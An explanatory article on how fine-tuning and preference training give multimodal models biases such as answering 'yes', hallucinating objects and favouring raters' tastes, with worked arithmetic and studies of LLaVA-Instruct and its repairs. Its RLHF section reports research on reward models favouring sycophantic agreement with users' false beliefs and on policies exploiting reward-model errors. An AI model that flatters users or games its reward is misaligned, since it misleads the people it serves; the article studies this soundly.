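# How fine-tuning and preference data introduce bias in multimodal models

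## How training examples and preference labels shape a multimodal model

A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, most often text and images. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of an open fridge and ask what to cook. An *image generator* takes a text prompt and produces a picture or a video. Both get their general abilities from pretraining on very large collections of data, but much of how they respond comes from two later, far smaller stages. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), also called visual instruction tuning when the examples include images, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from judgements about which of two outputs is better.

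Fine-tuning and preference training both teach a model the patterns in their data. Developers want most of these patterns, such as answering a question instead of continuing it. But the model also learns patterns nobody meant to teach, such as tending to say "yes", mentioning things that are not in the picture, and favoring long answers or certain faces. Researchers call all of these unintended patterns biases, which is a little unfortunate because they arise in different ways and need different fixes.

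### The parts of the model and the order of training

Most vision-language models have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A *connector* (or projector) maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The *language model* then processes the mapped vectors like words, together with the question, and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the influential model LLaVA this way, with a single matrix as the connector. The connector can be small even when the language model is very large. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion by training only a connector of 50 million.

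Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two steps. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, so that it mapped image vectors to a region the language model could use. They then unfroze the language model and tuned it together with the matrix on 158,000 instruction examples. Newer recipes have more steps but follow a similar order. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts on a little over 2 trillion. After that, the team used SFT on roughly 1.2 million samples, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning.

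*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift from late fusion, which connects a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, to early fusion, which includes images from the start of pretraining. It argues that early fusion prevents "vision laziness". In *Youtu-VL 2.0*, the Youtu Foundation Model Team (2026) mixed text and image data throughout 15.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, although it used an existing encoder. Early fusion changes what a model can do before fine-tuning starts, but the later training stages use the same formulas, so the arithmetic below applies to both approaches.

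An image generator works in the opposite direction, turning a prompt into a picture. It usually does this by diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image is left. Some systems combine both directions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), for example, uses next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. Developers tune image generators, too, on chosen examples and on people's preferences between pictures.

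### What a model copies from example answers

An SFT example consists of an image $v$, an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$. The model $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this loss, averaged over all the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})$$

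Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm throughout. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and about 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1. In LLaVA's training, as in most later work, the loss includes only the tokens of the answer, not those of the question.

The formula has no term for whether an example answer is true, so training updates the parameters the same way for false answers as for true ones. It also has no term for whether the model uses the image $v$. If the wording of a question makes the next token predictable, the model can lower its loss without using $v$.

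Minimizing the loss also pushes the model to match the answer frequencies in its training data. Suppose a group of training questions look the same to the model, and a fraction $q$ of them have the answer "yes". If the model gives "yes" probability $p$, its average loss on these questions is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. So a model with enough data and capacity ends up answering "yes" to these questions as often as "yes" appeared in their training answers.

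Suppose someone shows a model a murky photograph and asks whether there is a dog in it. The features the encoder extracts are three times as common in photographs without a dog as in photographs with one, so the image evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. If 90% of the training answers to such questions were "yes", the odds of "yes" before accounting for the image are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by one third, which gives 3 to 1, so the model assigns "yes" a probability of 75%.

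If the same model is trained on a balanced set, half "yes" and half "no", the starting odds are 1 to 1. The same evidence then shifts the odds to 1 to 3, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 25%. This difference can arise even if every answer in both training sets is correct. With the skewed set, the evidence in the picture must favour "absent" by more than 9 to 1 before "no" becomes the likelier answer. If the developer sets the model to always output its most probable answer, as is common, the model trained on the skewed set will answer "yes" on every such photograph, although it gives "yes" a probability of 75%.

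This idealised example assumes that training reaches the minimum loss and that photographs with dogs look alike in both sets. The skew towards "yes" is an error when the share of "yes" answers in training differs from the share in use. If "yes" is the true answer to nine in ten of the questions users ask, then 75% is the right degree of confidence, and the balanced model says "no" too readily.

### Quality, representativeness and the meanings of "bias"

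Data quality and representativeness are separate properties of training data. *Data quality* is how far each answer or label is correct and supported by its image, which a checker can assess one example at a time. *Representativeness* is how closely the mix of images, questions, languages, people and raters matches the intended use. Assessing it requires looking at the dataset as a whole.

The Qwen team worked on both the quality and the representativeness of its training examples. To improve quality, it used rules to remove repetitive or incomplete answers and reward models to score the rest for correctness and accurate use of the image. To make the data more representative, it made one third of the samples text-only and included languages beyond the main Chinese and English, as well as conversations about one image and about several. These aims can conflict. The team discarded questions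 whose answers it could not readily verify, which is sensible for quality, but a model trained on the rest sees fewer such questions than its users may ask.

In their survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) classify the shortage of "no" answers in instruction data as a quality problem. Under the definitions above, it is a problem of representativeness, because each "yes" may be correct. This affects how to repair the data. Rechecking the answers would find nothing to fix, while adding questions about absent objects would change the balance of "yes" and "no" answers.

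The plainest sense of "bias" is *skewed answer frequencies*, as in the dog example. Bai and colleagues report a real case. Most instruction examples affirm what a picture contains, and models trained on them tend to say "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

*Language bias* is a model's reliance on patterns learned from text when it should rely on the image. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a red banana as yellow because bananas in text are yellow. One way to look for this bias is to test a model without the images, as Lee and colleagues did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures. Their largest model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. A high score without images shows how much of a "visual" score can come from text, but it does not prove bias, because a model can legitimately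 answer some questions through knowledge or good guessing.

While tuning a version of LLaVA, Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked how much more probable the example answers became when the model had the image and when it had only the text. The two curves were nearly identical, and Chen and Li conclude that text drives most of the improvement. A milder reading is that any fine-tuning teaches the length, tone and format of the answers, which would raise both curves even in a model that uses its images well. A related problem is the *text-only shortcut*, a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred answer without the image. The Qwen team guarded against something similar in its reasoning data by removing mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve without the figure.

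*Object hallucination* means naming an object that is not in the image. (Bai and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include wrong colours, counts and relations.) It is a symptom, and the same error can have different causes. A model may say there is a microwave in a picture of a kitchen because its training answers were mostly "yes", because kitchens and microwaves are often mentioned together in text, or because its encoder misread a cupboard.

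Finally, *social bias* means systematic differences in how a model treats or depicts groups of people. Detecting it usually requires comparing many outputs across groups, since one picture of a male surgeon is unobjectionable on its own. Unrepresentative training images can cause this bias, and so can raters' shared taste, even when the images they judge are accurate.

### From preference labels to a trained model

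Preference training needs only a judgement between two answers, rather than a good answer to imitate. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, were the first to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a vision-language model. They showed crowdworkers an image, a conversation and two possible replies, and asked which reply had fewer hallucinations. If the replies tied, the workers chose the more helpful one.

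RLHF first turns such choices into a score. A *reward model* $r_\phi(x,v,y)$, with parameters $\phi$, assigns a number to answer $y$ for instruction $x$ and image $v$. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward loss is then

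$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,v,y_w)-r_\phi(x,v,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference data. Next, the developer trains the model itself to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,v)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,v,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,v)\big)\Big]$$

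The outer average runs over instructions and images, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the model being trained, called the *policy*, generates the answers. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

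The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Sun and colleagues encountered this problem early on, when their reward model, initialised from the SFT model, sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

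The objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,v)=\frac{1}{Z(x,v)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,v,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x,v)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: start from the reference policy and multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. When comparing two answers $Z$ drops out, so the odds between them change by a factor of $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, with $\Delta r$ the difference in reward.

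Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same fact to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z$ that is the same for both answers. Put that into the Bradley–Terry loss, let the $Z$ terms cancel, and the result is a loss on the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,v)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its level in the reference policy. The loss is then

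$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. DPO is popular partly because it doesn't need a separate reward model or fresh answers sampled from the policy during training. It does still need a frozen copy of the reference policy for comparison.

### A slight taste and a large effect

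Suppose two answers describe an image equally well and differ only in that one ends with a cheerful remark. Raters choose the cheerful version 60% of the time, although they should have no preference. To match them, the reward model needs $\sigma(\Delta r)=0.6$, so the fitted gap is $\Delta r=\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Anyone inspecting the reward model might well overlook a gap this small.

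At the optimum, the odds of the cheerful ending change by a factor of $\exp(\ln 1.5/\beta)=1.5^{1/\beta}$. Chen and Li, for example, set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their DPO runs, which makes the factor $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model added the cheerful ending half the time, the optimal model would add it 98% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share with the remark, if the reference has 50% | Share with the remark, if the reference has 10% |
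|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

The model matches the raters' 60% only when $\beta=1$ and the reference model favors neither option. A mismatch in other cases is expected, because the objective favors high reward rather than matching how often people choose each option. Even a small reward advantage, if it is always available, makes it worthwhile to choose the same option nearly every time.

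DPO leads to the same result. *BA-DPO* (2026) defines a policy's tilt towards an attribute as $\beta$ times the change in its log-odds from the reference model. To fit labels that split 60:40, the tilt must equal $\ln 1.5$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the log-odds must change by $10\ln 1.5$.

There is decent evidence that something like this happens in text models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which a user states a false belief. They had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they sampled several answers and kept the top-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others, so optimisation favoured whichever kind of answer had the higher average reward.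 *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers.

The factor of 58 describes the exact optimum, so it is still not a forecast of what training will produce. Shapira and colleagues stress that real reward models learn from finite comparisons and that limited capacity and compute constrain the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step, only approximates the optimum, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that its clipping and KL monitoring are meant to limit the size of updates. DPO runs are also short, and a policy that stops training early will have moved only part of the way to the optimum. Chen and Li, for example, made three passes over 5,700 pairs with their smaller model.

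With only 100 comparisons, a true 60% preference for the cheerful ending could easily be measured as anything from about 50% to 70%. At $\beta=0.1$, the corresponding factors run from 1 to almost 4,800, because the exponent magnifies sampling error as well as the raters' preferences. Errors in the reward model can also move a policy further than the raters' real preferences would. Still, the calculation shows that a near-even split among raters doesn't guarantee near-even outputs from the model.

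### Who writes the answers and who judges them

These data come from people, text-only language models, and models that accept images. People write captions and answers and compare model outputs. Sun and colleagues reused about 122,000 human-made questions and captions from older datasets for their SFT stage. Text-only language models write answers about an image from a description of it. GPT-4 did this for LLaVA, using captions and object coordinates. Models that accept images can write or judge data from the image itself. Kimi-K3 generated the questions and answers for the 131,072 conversations on which Lee and colleagues trained their connector. The Qwen team used its earlier vision-language models to rewrite captions, filter answers and score outputs during reinforcement learning. A model that supplies training outputs or scores is the *teacher*, and the model trained on them is the *student*.

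In 2023, GPT-4 and then GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, were the obvious teacher models for reasons of cost and scale. Liu and colleagues had few instruction examples with images, and they considered crowd work slow and the task hard to define for crowdworkers. Collecting preference labels from people raises the same difficulty. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) calls human feedback the gold standard but cites one project that occupied 58 annotators and experts for two months. A model can label at any hour and applies the same standard throughout.

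Nguyen and colleagues count that consistency as an advantage but caution that a model's feedback carries the model's own biases. The last example suggests that this caution matters. Human raters disagree about cheerful endings, which keeps the fitted gap small. If a single judge that picks the cheerful version nine times in ten replaces them, the gap grows from $\ln 1.5$ to $\ln 9$. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor at the optimum then grows from 58 to about 3.5 billion.

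## LLaVA-Instruct: answers written by a model that could not see the images

Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's instruction examples with a text-only GPT-4, which had no access to the images. The resulting dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, became a standard part of the training data for other models. Several teams later edited the dataset and measured what changed, which makes it useful for studying how errors pass from training data to a model.

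### How GPT-4 described pictures from text

The images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that people had already captioned and marked with boxes around objects of 80 types. For each image, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 five captions and a list of boxes, each with a label such as "backpack" and four numbers for its position. They also wrote a few sample responses for GPT-4 to imitate. These samples were the only human annotation besides COCO's captions and boxes.

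GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations about the objects in a picture and their number, actions and positions. It also wrote 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions, such as what difficulties the people in the scene face. The prompt for the conversations included the instruction to "answer all questions as you are seeing the image". It allowed only questions with a definite answer, including questions about things that were clearly absent. This permitted "no" answers, and one of the samples contained one, but the prompt set no quota for them.

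In one example that Liu and colleagues print, the photograph shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. GPT-4's description counts two backpacks and two suitcases. But the boxes for one backpack and one suitcase overlap by about 95%, so they almost certainly mark a single bag with two labels, which someone looking at the picture would count once. GPT-4 also describes all three people as packing the car together, although one person's box is less than a quarter as tall as the largest, so that person may be a bystander. It places the other suitcase near the centre of the parking area, but neither the captions nor the boxes indicate where that is.

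GPT-4 filled gaps in its input with plausible guesses, but it had little basis for guessing details that the input omitted entirely, such as the wording on a sign that no caption mentioned.

*HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many such errors the whole dataset contains. It uses an object detector to search the images for each object mentioned in the answers, and an image-text matching model to check attributes and relations. By this count, 28.1% of sentences named an object that was not in the image, 33.7% gave an object a wrong attribute and 36.0% stated a wrong relation between objects. These figures are rough, since any object the detector misses counts as an error in the text.

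### CHAIR and POPE

Two measures of object hallucination recur in this literature. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) has a model describe images and compares the objects it names with the annotated ones. It comes in two versions, which papers usually report as percentages:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}\qquad\quad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

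CHAIR relies on hand-written rules to find the objects in a caption, and the rules miss many. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, listed the objects in 100 of LLaVA's captions by hand and found that a rule-based parser had caught only 59% of them. CHAIR can also overcount errors in long captions, which may name real objects that the annotators left out.

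Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid parsing captions. POPE asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Their main test used 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

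- *Random* questions ask about any absent object.
- *Popular* questions ask about the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- *Adversarial* questions ask about the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a fork when there is a plate.

Since half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is higher, at 66.7%. It therefore helps to check how often a model answers "yes" as well as its score.

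### LLaVA's errors in 2023

When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for short captions, 32.7% of the captions named an object that was not in the image, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model. This was surprising because LLaVA was much more capable in most ways. Li and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made hallucination worse.

Part of the gap comes from caption length. Of the objects LLaVA named, 10.5% were absent from the image, compared with 7.1% for OSCAR. If errors fall independently on the objects a model names, these scores correspond to about 3.6 objects per caption for LLaVA and 1.9 for OSCAR. At OSCAR's error rate, captions naming 3.6 objects would contain a mistake about 23% of the time, so by this rough calculation, the extra objects account for about half the gap. LLaVA also wrote longer answers when Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description"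 instead of "a short caption", and its $\text{CHAIR}_S$ rose to 62.7%.

Li and colleagues also looked at which objects the models invented. COCO labels 80 types of object, and the ten most frequent accounted for 46% of the objects LLaVA hallucinated and between 42% and 55% for the three other models. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. These two patterns are hard to separate, since a common object often appears with almost anything.

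On POPE's random questions, LLaVA said "yes" 95% of the time. It recognised nearly every object that was present, but its scores imply that it answered "no" for only 9% of the absent ones. On the adversarial questions, it did so for fewer than 2%.

LLaVA's captions were much more accurate than its POPE answers. About nine in ten of the objects it named were in the images, which would be surprising if it "saw" nine in ten of the absent objects that POPE asked about. Most of its "yes" answers probably came from a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the image. Li and colleagues found that POPE answers closely matched captions, but they tested this on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which gave a more even mix of "yes" and "no" answers.

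Liu and colleagues had noticed a similar mistake when they showed LLaVA a photo of a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries. Asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. They suggested that it processed the image as a "bag of patches" without registering how the parts fit together. A tendency to say "yes" would explain the answer equally well.

### Why the correlations do not prove the cause

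The evidence so far does not establish that training on LLaVA-Instruct caused the models' tendency to report common objects that are not in the image or their tendency to answer "yes".

Li and colleagues counted object frequencies in COCO's annotations, not in the instruction text. People, chairs and cars are also common in web images and in ordinary writing, so a model could have learned to expect them during pretraining. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) lists three web collections for MiniGPT-4's pretraining and a small set of its own for instruction tuning, with no COCO data in either stage. Yet the ten most frequent COCO objects made up 46% of MiniGPT-4's hallucinated objects, the same share as for LLaVA. Object frequency may still matter, but this suggests that models need not learn it from LLaVA-Instruct.

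The evidence that LLaVA's data introduced a bias looks stronger for the habit of answering "yes". LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, another open model from 2023, were both trained on this data and said "yes" to more than 95% of random questions. MiniGPT-4, which was not trained on it, said "yes" to 55%. But these models also differ in their encoders, language models and training methods.

Yu and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they tuned MiniGPT-4 itself on LLaVA's data. Its accuracy and F1 score on the random questions imply that it then said "yes" about 62% of the time. This is well short of LLaVA's 95%, so the same data does not bias every model equally toward "yes". One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues trained only MiniGPT-4's connector, while LLaVA's training also changed the language model.

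Finding out what the data contributes requires changing it while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. Three projects did roughly this, each with a different idea of what was wrong with the data.

### LRV-Instruction: adding questions about absent things

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues, a separate team from LLaVA's, blamed hallucination on the shortage of "no" answers in training data. They had GPT-4 write 400,000 new instructions, many of them deliberately misleading. Some asked about objects or activities that were not in the picture. Others gave an object in the picture a false attribute, such as the wrong colour of trousers. Others misstated facts from charts and news photographs, such as a question about influenza in France for a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan.

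GPT-4 could not see these images either, but it had more information about them. The photographs came from Visual Genome, which typically has captions and boxes for 21 regions of each image. The prompt also included a warning that heavily overlapping boxes may refer to the same object; the mistake in the SUV example was to treat such boxes as separate objects. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable. The dataset was therefore more balanced than LLaVA's, but it still contained many errors.

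Replacing only the LLaVA portion of mPLUG-Owl's tuning data with LRV-Instruction improved its accuracy on two benchmarks. On the yes-or-no questions of MME, a broad benchmark with 14 tasks, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% where the right answer was "no", and from 62% to 69% where it was "yes". On POPE, it rose from 52% to 86% on random questions but only from 60% to 65% on adversarial ones. This pattern makes sense if the new data taught the model to say "no" but did little to change its tendency to associate certain objects with each other.

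The swap changed the images, the tasks and the length of the answers as well as the share of negatives, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. Liu, Lin and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment, varying the ratio of positive to negative instructions. As the share of negatives grew, accuracy on negative questions rose, while accuracy on positive questions fell from 95% with two positives per negative to 92% with equal numbers and 87% with two negatives per positive. With only negative examples, it fell to 10% because the model had learned to say "no" to nearly everything. This is the strongest evidence here that the mix of answers in the tuning data causes "yes" or "no" bias, and it is consistent with the arithmetic of the murky dog photograph.

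Other teams had mixed results with the same dataset. Hu and colleagues found that training MiniGPT-4 on LRV-Instruction raised its accuracy on random POPE questions from 55% to 73%. But on VHTest, a benchmark of difficult generated images, its accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on counting and from 47% to 33% on the orientation of objects. Yu and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 wrote more accurate but less detailed descriptions after this training. In their POPE test, the model did worse than after training on LLaVA's own data, and its scores imply that it said "yes" about 80% of the time, so a balanced dataset evidently does not guarantee balanced answers. Scores for the same model also vary so much between labs that only comparisons within one study are worth much. For example, MiniGPT-4's starting accuracy on random questions was 78% in Li and colleagues' test and 55% in Hu and colleagues'.

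### HalluciDoctor: removing false phrases and breaking up familiar pairs

Yu and colleagues preferred to repair the existing answers. Their method, HalluciDoctor, splits each answer into small claims about objects, attributes and relations, and has ChatGPT write a question for each claim. Three vision-language models then answer each question using the image. A scoring model compares their answers with the original claim, and if the average agreement is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim from the answer. By the detector-based count, this reduced the share of LLaVA-Instruct sentences that name an absent object from 28.1% to 8.3%.

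The second step addresses co-occurrence. Suppose the training data often show cars with roads, and a model has learned to mention a car whenever it sees a road. HalluciDoctor looks for scenes where a car would be unusual but still plausible. For every other type of object $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of images it shares with cars and $m_i$ the number it shares with roads, the car's most frequent companion. If $n^*$ is the number of images that show both a car and a road, the score for object $i$ is

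$$S_i=\frac{n^*}{n_i}\times\frac{m_i}{n^*}=\frac{m_i}{n_i}$$

as long as $n_i$ is at least 1 and neither count exceeds $n^*$. The score is high for things that are often near roads but rarely near cars. Sheep might be an example. HalluciDoctor then pastes a generated car into a picture of sheep and adds a sentence saying that the car is there.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on each version of the data, with the other settings unchanged. The first column of results below gives the share of sentences that name an object not in the image, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns.

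| Tuning data | Sentences with an absent object | POPE accuracy, random | POPE accuracy, adversarial | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 35.0% | 75.1% | 63.2% | 1,149 |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9% | 64.4% | 60.7% | 1,162 |
| LLaVA-Instruct, false phrases removed | 19.6% | 79.1% | 68.5% | 1,207 |
| The same, with added pasted-object examples | 16.6% | 80.1% | 71.9% | 1,276 |

Removing false phrases nearly halved the rate of sentences that mentioned an absent object, which is good evidence that errors in the training answers cause errors in the model's descriptions. For mPLUG-Owl, the rate also fell, from 32.6% to 22.2%. Adding the pasted objects then raised accuracy by one point on random POPE questions and 3.4 points on adversarial ones. One would expect a larger gain on adversarial questions if familiar pairings were part of the problem, but this evidence is weaker than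 the first result because this step also added new images and sentences.

The models that cleaned the data are related to those that scored the result, which weakens the evaluation. MiniGPT-4 was one of the three judges of its own training data. Still, human raters who compared 200 instructions also found the cleaned version more accurate, with a total score of 451 against 371 for the original. They rated the two versions almost equal in quality.

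Stricter filtering made the model worse. When Yu and colleagues raised the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the average hallucination rate fell only from 13.8% to 13.6%, while the MME score fell from 1,207 to 739. At the higher threshold, the method deleted almost everything, including true statements.

### Targeted data: asking a model about its own mistakes

Hu and colleagues pointed out that different models invent different objects. On 2,000 COCO images, MiniGPT-4 most often added clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl added people and cars. Only one object appeared in both models' top ten. The objects GPT-4 made up for LRV-Instruction differed from both models' and were sometimes implausible, such as a giraffe in an indoor scene. A model learns little from denying objects like these, because it would never have mentioned them.

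The method first has the model describe an image. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the description, and an object detector checks which are in the image. Templates then turn the results into questions with "yes" and "no" answers about the existence, attributes, positions and relations of the objects. This produced 79,000 examples for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl.

Training on the targeted examples raised MiniGPT-4's average POPE accuracy from 53% to 76%, compared with 70% after training on LRV-Instruction. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 58% to 67% with the targeted examples and to 65% with LRV-Instruction. Hu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on MiniGPT-4, using the same images and 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from each method, and the targeted examples again did better.

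This supports the idea that the choice of absent things in the training questions matters. But the targeted data also use the same template for existence questions as POPE, "Is there a {object} in the image?", while LRV-Instruction's questions are worded in many different ways. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the test format. Putting LRV-Instruction's objects into the same template could separate the two effects.

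The results on VHTest were mostly encouraging. MiniGPT-4's average accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, and it got better at reading text in images, even though the new data did not cover this skill. However, its accuracy on orientation dropped from 47% to 40%, and mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on counting dropped from 45% to 33%.

### Newer measurements

These experiments all used models from 2023, and even then not every model did as badly as the worst ones. On the random POPE questions, InstructBLIP, whose tuning data came from many public datasets with short answers, answered "yes" 55% of the time and was right 89% of the time. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, also handled simple questions about missing objects well. But on HallusionBench, a harder test with charts and other kinds of images, Liu, Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 was right 92% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 15%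 of the time when it was "no". So a model can appear free of "yes" bias on easy questions and still show it on hard ones.

In 2025, Datta and Sundararaman asked whether the objects a model has already named lead it to invent others. For each hallucinated object, they checked whether it was the one that appeared most often in the training data with an object mentioned earlier in the caption. This was true of 20% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's. They do not report the share for correctly named objects, which presumably also follow common pairings, so it is hard to say how much of this pattern is specific to errors.

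Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, studied models that read 3D scans of rooms. The more often an object appeared in the dataset, the more often the models reported it in rooms where it was absent. Some of these error rates must be based on very few cases, though. Floors appear in 1,506 of the 1,513 scans, so a model could wrongly report one in at most seven rooms.

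The first of these studies tested the same 2023 models as before, and the second tested a different kind of model, so neither shows whether the effects persist in the vision-language models of 2026. It would be easy to check for "yes" bias by running balanced questions on a current model, preferably with harder images than POPE's, and reporting how often it answers "yes". Frequency effects are harder to test because COCO's object counts, already an imperfect stand-in for LLaVA's training data, are of very little use for a model with as much pretraining data as Qwen3-VL.

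## ShareGPT4V and PixMo: captions written by GPT-4V and captions spoken by people

The text-only GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA's training data had to guess at anything the captions and boxes left out. When OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, researchers could give it the picture itself. This removed one source of error, but models trained on its output could now copy GPT-4V's misreadings of images as well as its way of writing. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoided vision-language teachers and had people describe pictures aloud.

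### Giving the teacher the picture

*ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected about 100,000 images and had GPT-4V describe each one in detail. Half the images came from COCO. Most of the others came from web collections and a segmentation dataset, with small groups of artworks, landmarks, celebrities and pictures containing text. The team wrote a different prompt for each kind of source. For ordinary photographs, the team asked for objects, colours, counts, positions and any written text. For landmarks and celebrities, it also supplied the name so that GPT-4V could add background knowledge. In every prompt, the team told GPT-4V to describe only what it could determine confidently and to "minimize aesthetic descriptions as much as possible".

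ShareGPT4V's captions average 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's detailed descriptions and 52 for COCO's captions. For a photograph of a railway station, LLaVA's description, written by text-only GPT-4, includes a count of eight people and speculation about why someone had put down a backpack. GPT-4V's caption includes the text "Platform 2" and the wording of two warning signs, which COCO's captions for the picture don't mention.

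Pretraining needs far more than 100,000 captions, so Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Share-Captioner, on GPT-4V's captions and used it to describe another 1.2 million images. Ten volunteers compared the two models' captions for 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V's 38% of the time and Share-Captioner's 35%, and otherwise rated them comparable. This suggests Share-Captioner wrote about as well as GPT-4V, although people can prefer a caption without noticing its mistakes.

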